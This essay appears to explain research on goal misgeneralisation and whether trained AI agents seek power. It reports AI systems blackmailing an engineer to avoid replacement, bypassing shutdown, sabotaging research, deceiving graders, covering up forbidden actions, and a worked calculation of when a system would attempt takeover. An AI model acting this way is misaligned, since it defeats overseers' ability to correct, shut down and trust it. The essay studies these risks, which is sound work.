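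This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. Thorstad describes a similar agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

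### Goals that fit the training

These mistakes were harmless, but Krakovna and Kramar ask whether unintended goals would tend to favour power. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. For the ticket assistant, the set contains both of the goals above and many others, since a reward function can assign any value to a state that never came up in training. They assume that training selects one member of the set at random, with each equally likely.

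The agent now reaches a new state in which it can shut down. Suppose that every state it could reach from there, including the shutdown state, is also new, and that no reward is negative. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If shutting down is still the best choice, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with the reward of one of those states produces a goal under which the agent should avoid shutdown. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in training.

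If *n* places could trade rewards with shutdown in this way, Turner and Tadepalli's result about multiple swaps implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour staying on, or 90% if *n* is 9. A place counts only if the agent can reach it soon enough for the rewards from repeated visits to outweigh a single reward. If the agent can stay in a place for good, that place counts when it can be reached within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

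The argument works best if the agent could not reach the new places during training. If it could have, a goal that put a large reward there would have drawn it away from its tasks, and so would not fit the training. The argument also depends on ruling out negative rewards. A user in a hurry might describe the request as a reward of -1 for every step the agent keeps running. This goal favours stopping, and may still do so after two of its rewards are swapped.

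### What a wider range of requests changes

Training on more kinds of request leaves fewer goals compatible with that training. A single well-handled refund rules out the goal "complete payments", even though that goal fits a thousand ticket purchases. Wider training also leaves fewer new states whose rewards can be swapped with shutdown's. If only one of nine such states remains, the same count guarantees that at least 50% of compatible goals oppose shutdown, down from 90%. Training on requests to stop prevents the swap, because once an agent has learned to shut down when asked, shutdown is no longer a new state.

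However, a state is a complete description of a situation, so training on even a billion requests would cover only a tiny share of the possible states. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, training doesn't constrain the rewards of the remaining states. An agent trained on a billion requests could therefore be as unpredictable as one trained on ten in a region that neither has visited. Training on a wide range of requests is much more useful if what an agent learns in one situation also shapes its goals in similar ones, an effect the model leaves out.

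Training on varied requests may also remove narrow goals and leave general ones. Both "do what the user asked" and "get a high score" fit ticket purchases, essays and software repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable systems will probably develop broad goals that people did not intend, and will behave well as long as they expect supervisors to penalise anything else. The rewards for this good behaviour would then reinforce the unintended goals behind it. More requests of the same kind could not distinguish such a system from a helpful one, because both would do the same thing.

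### Learning from similar cases

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended pet albino snake will normally walk away, even if they have never been in that situation. Under the assumption, an agent would walk away at most half the time, and less often with every bad option added. As in Thorstad's example of the old lady, extra options should not matter so much. Thorstad argues that modern systems learn what snakes and theft are, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests should usually honour them in new settings.

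Turner also pointed out that practical reward functions depend on features of a situation, such as points scored, so it makes sense to swap rewards between features but not between arbitrary states. This restriction can strengthen or weaken the case that agents seek power. In one of Turner's small environments, going left leads to two places to settle, one marked with a triangle. Going right leads to three, one marked with a circle and one with a star. His theorems guarantee that at least half of a goal's rearranged versions favour going right if the goal can reward each place separately, and at least two thirds if it can reward only shapes. Coarser features can also remove the majority altogether, as when the rooms in the Dreamland example merged into one outcome.

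Turner later went further and concluded that treating the training reward as the agent's goal is a mistake. In the methods developers use, a reward mainly determines how much an attempt changes the network. A reward for buying the right ticket strengthens whatever computation led to the purchase, and that computation need not represent the reward. Another researcher had told Turner years earlier that optimal policies were a poor guide to real agents. For example, networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for outcomes, and could then do well on almost any training reward without seeking power. Turner resisted this criticism and has since called resisting it a serious error.

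He still thinks that the theorems are informative about an agent that plans by comparing how much it values different outcomes. But if he is right, a log of user requests shows only what an agent learned from. To apply the theorems, we would also need to know whether the agent plans this way and, if so, what it values.

Thorstad expects capable systems to learn roughly the right values. In the paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad argues that exposure to more environments narrows the range of likely mistakes, much as it does in people. The agent with the keys had seen almost nothing except keys and chests, whereas a language model has read about nearly every area of human life. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model,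 which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad adds that a slightly wrong goal need not be dangerous. For example, a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have no reason to disempower anyone.

The remark about green tea is fair, but GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence. It shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it in a conversation. An agent with tools, a task and an obstacle may behave differently.

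### How training carries over in recent models

A small experiment reproduces the ticket assistant's ambiguity in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. A general liking for either affordable things or American things would explain these preferences. Before this training, one copy had been trained on documents that gave the first explanation, and the other on documents that gave the second. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

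The same examples can therefore teach different goals, as Krakovna and Kramar suppose. But the team could use the text each copy had been given beforehand to predict which goal it would learn. This is strong evidence that the possible goals are not equally likely, though that would not be reassuring if the earlier text had favored a harmful goal.

Anthropic found a more worrying failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test, an AI agent learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but carried over poorly to agents. They suspect that in unfamiliar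 situations the model fell back on what it had read about AI, including science fiction.

The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
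| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | About 1% |

The advice in the last row came from ordinary chats, and the team needed only 1/28 as much of it as of the material in the row above. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. So a good score can mean little more than that the training closely resembled the test.

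Varying the chat exercises by adding descriptions of tools made the model's behaviour in the agent tests improve faster, even though the model had no use for the tools in those exercises. A few requests of a different kind would probably do more to determine an agent's goals than a thousand more train-ticket requests.

Other attempts have been less successful. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on as many about AI systems behaving badly. They then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two did about equally well in most chat tests, and in tests of agents neither differed on average from a model trained without such documents. OpenAI used one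 type of fictional scenario and no safety training afterwards, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further safety training. It is hard to predict which lessons will carry over.

As Thorstad recounts, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether thirteen models would allow themselves to be shut down during a very modest task. They gave the models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models always complied once the instructions explained exactly how to comply.

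Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, which is plausible for the models that stopped when told. Still, the result counts against the view that small requests make agents harmless. The mathematics problems required no money or new access, but finishing them gave the models a reason to keep running. Few users think to mention shutdown when they ask for help with a calculation.

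Misbehaviour has also occurred outside fictional tests. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These reports suggest that wide reading and moral understanding have not yet narrowed misgeneralisation as much as Thorstad's argument implies, though the behaviour described is far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity that Thorstad has in mind.

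### Goals about text and goals about the world

A learned goal can also be about something different from the request. In the theorems, rewards mostly depend on the state of the world, but someone who asks for a poem may care only about the words. In an online exchange, a critic asked Turner about a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far. Every message leads to a new conversation, and the chatbot always has the same messages to choose from. If each conversation gets an independent random reward, every state has the same formal power. Turner agreed that the theorems then predict no tendency towards power, because nothing in such a model can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to send text.

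The critic found this hard to reconcile with common sense. If the chatbot's reward is the money a customer pays, a capable enough chatbot might find a message that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and keeps anyone from interfering. Turner answered that one goal might favour such a message even if most goals do not. He also thought the critic had switched from a model of text to a model of the world. Once the model includes money and an off switch, states differ in formal power again.

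The critic then proposed adding a log of the agent's actions to an ordinary environment. The log affects nothing, but because it records every action, no two histories lead to the same state, and formal power under independent random rewards becomes equal everywhere. Yet such a log presumably could not make an agent safe. Turner replied that the log changes which goals a random draw produces. Most of the new goals reward arbitrary entries in the log, such as a left turn at the third step. The old goals ignore the log, and avoiding shutdown serves them as well as before. The two came close to agreeing. The critic wanted to weight goals by how likely an AI system is to have them, and Turner expected the goals people actually give to have enough structure for the usual tendencies to return.

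The effect is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose an agent decides whether to shut down, then presses one of two buttons at each of three more steps. One button turns a lamp red and the other turns it green, but if the agent has shut down, the lamp stays dark whichever buttons it tries to press. The table assumes that every possibility gets an independent random reward.

| What the goal is about | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after carrying on | Goals that favour carrying on |
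|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of colours | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The sequence of attempted button presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Real requests can be about any of these things. "Turn the lamp green" is about the result, while "never press the left button" is about the agent's own actions. The kind of output an agent produces does not determine what its goal is about. An agent that only writes letters might have the goal of producing a letter that reads well, which is about text, or of getting a landlord to return a deposit, which is about the world.

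Training can give an agent goals that differ from its users' requests. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a grader likes its essays. The model could learn to aim at writing good essays, for which power is mostly useless, or at getting the grader's approval, which it might secure by deceiving the grader or tampering with the scores.

### Unintended goals that cost little

A desire for high scores differs from a desire to do what users ask, but it may be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an article from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, compares such a desire to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would lead almost anyone to steal if that were the only way to eat. If an AI system wants only a top score for its answer, its developer can easily record one. The article proposes satisfying such desires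 for as long as nobody catches the AI systems undermining human control.

Suppose a system values the promised reward at 0.99 of the best possible outcome, and getting caught leaves it with nothing. If it is 90% sure that the developer will keep the promise, cooperating has an expected value of 0.891, so a takeover is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 89.1%. If the system is only 50% sure, that threshold drops to 49.5%.

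If an agent has a goal like this, the size of a user's request is a poor guide to how much power would help the agent. Its goal is the same whether someone asks for a train time or a cure for a disease. If its score is already safe, it might have no use for extra power even during an enormous project. It might also cheat on a trivial task if cheating is the easiest way to score well.

A goal of getting high scores may be harder to satisfy than it sounds, because the system may want its score to influence the model that the company later deploys, or may want high scores as a route to lasting power. Even a goal that is easy to satisfy can become dangerous if developers refuse to satisfy it. Redwood Research describes a system that sometimes hides flaws in its work to get more reward. Its developers punish what they catch and keep training it, which teaches it to avoid detection, until it is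 confident enough to seize control of the rewards. An outsider could also win such a system over by offering what its developer withholds.

It is uncertain whether current models have such desires. In the article's test, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own when offered a choice between a guaranteed donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It is unclear how far to believe this denial, partly because a summary of the model's reasoning suggested that it regarded such preferences as unwelcome. A hidden ambitious goal would be a bigger problem. If a desire that is cheap to satisfy drives 90% of a system's unintended behaviour and a desire for power drives the rest, satisfying the first could leave the second as its main unintended motive.
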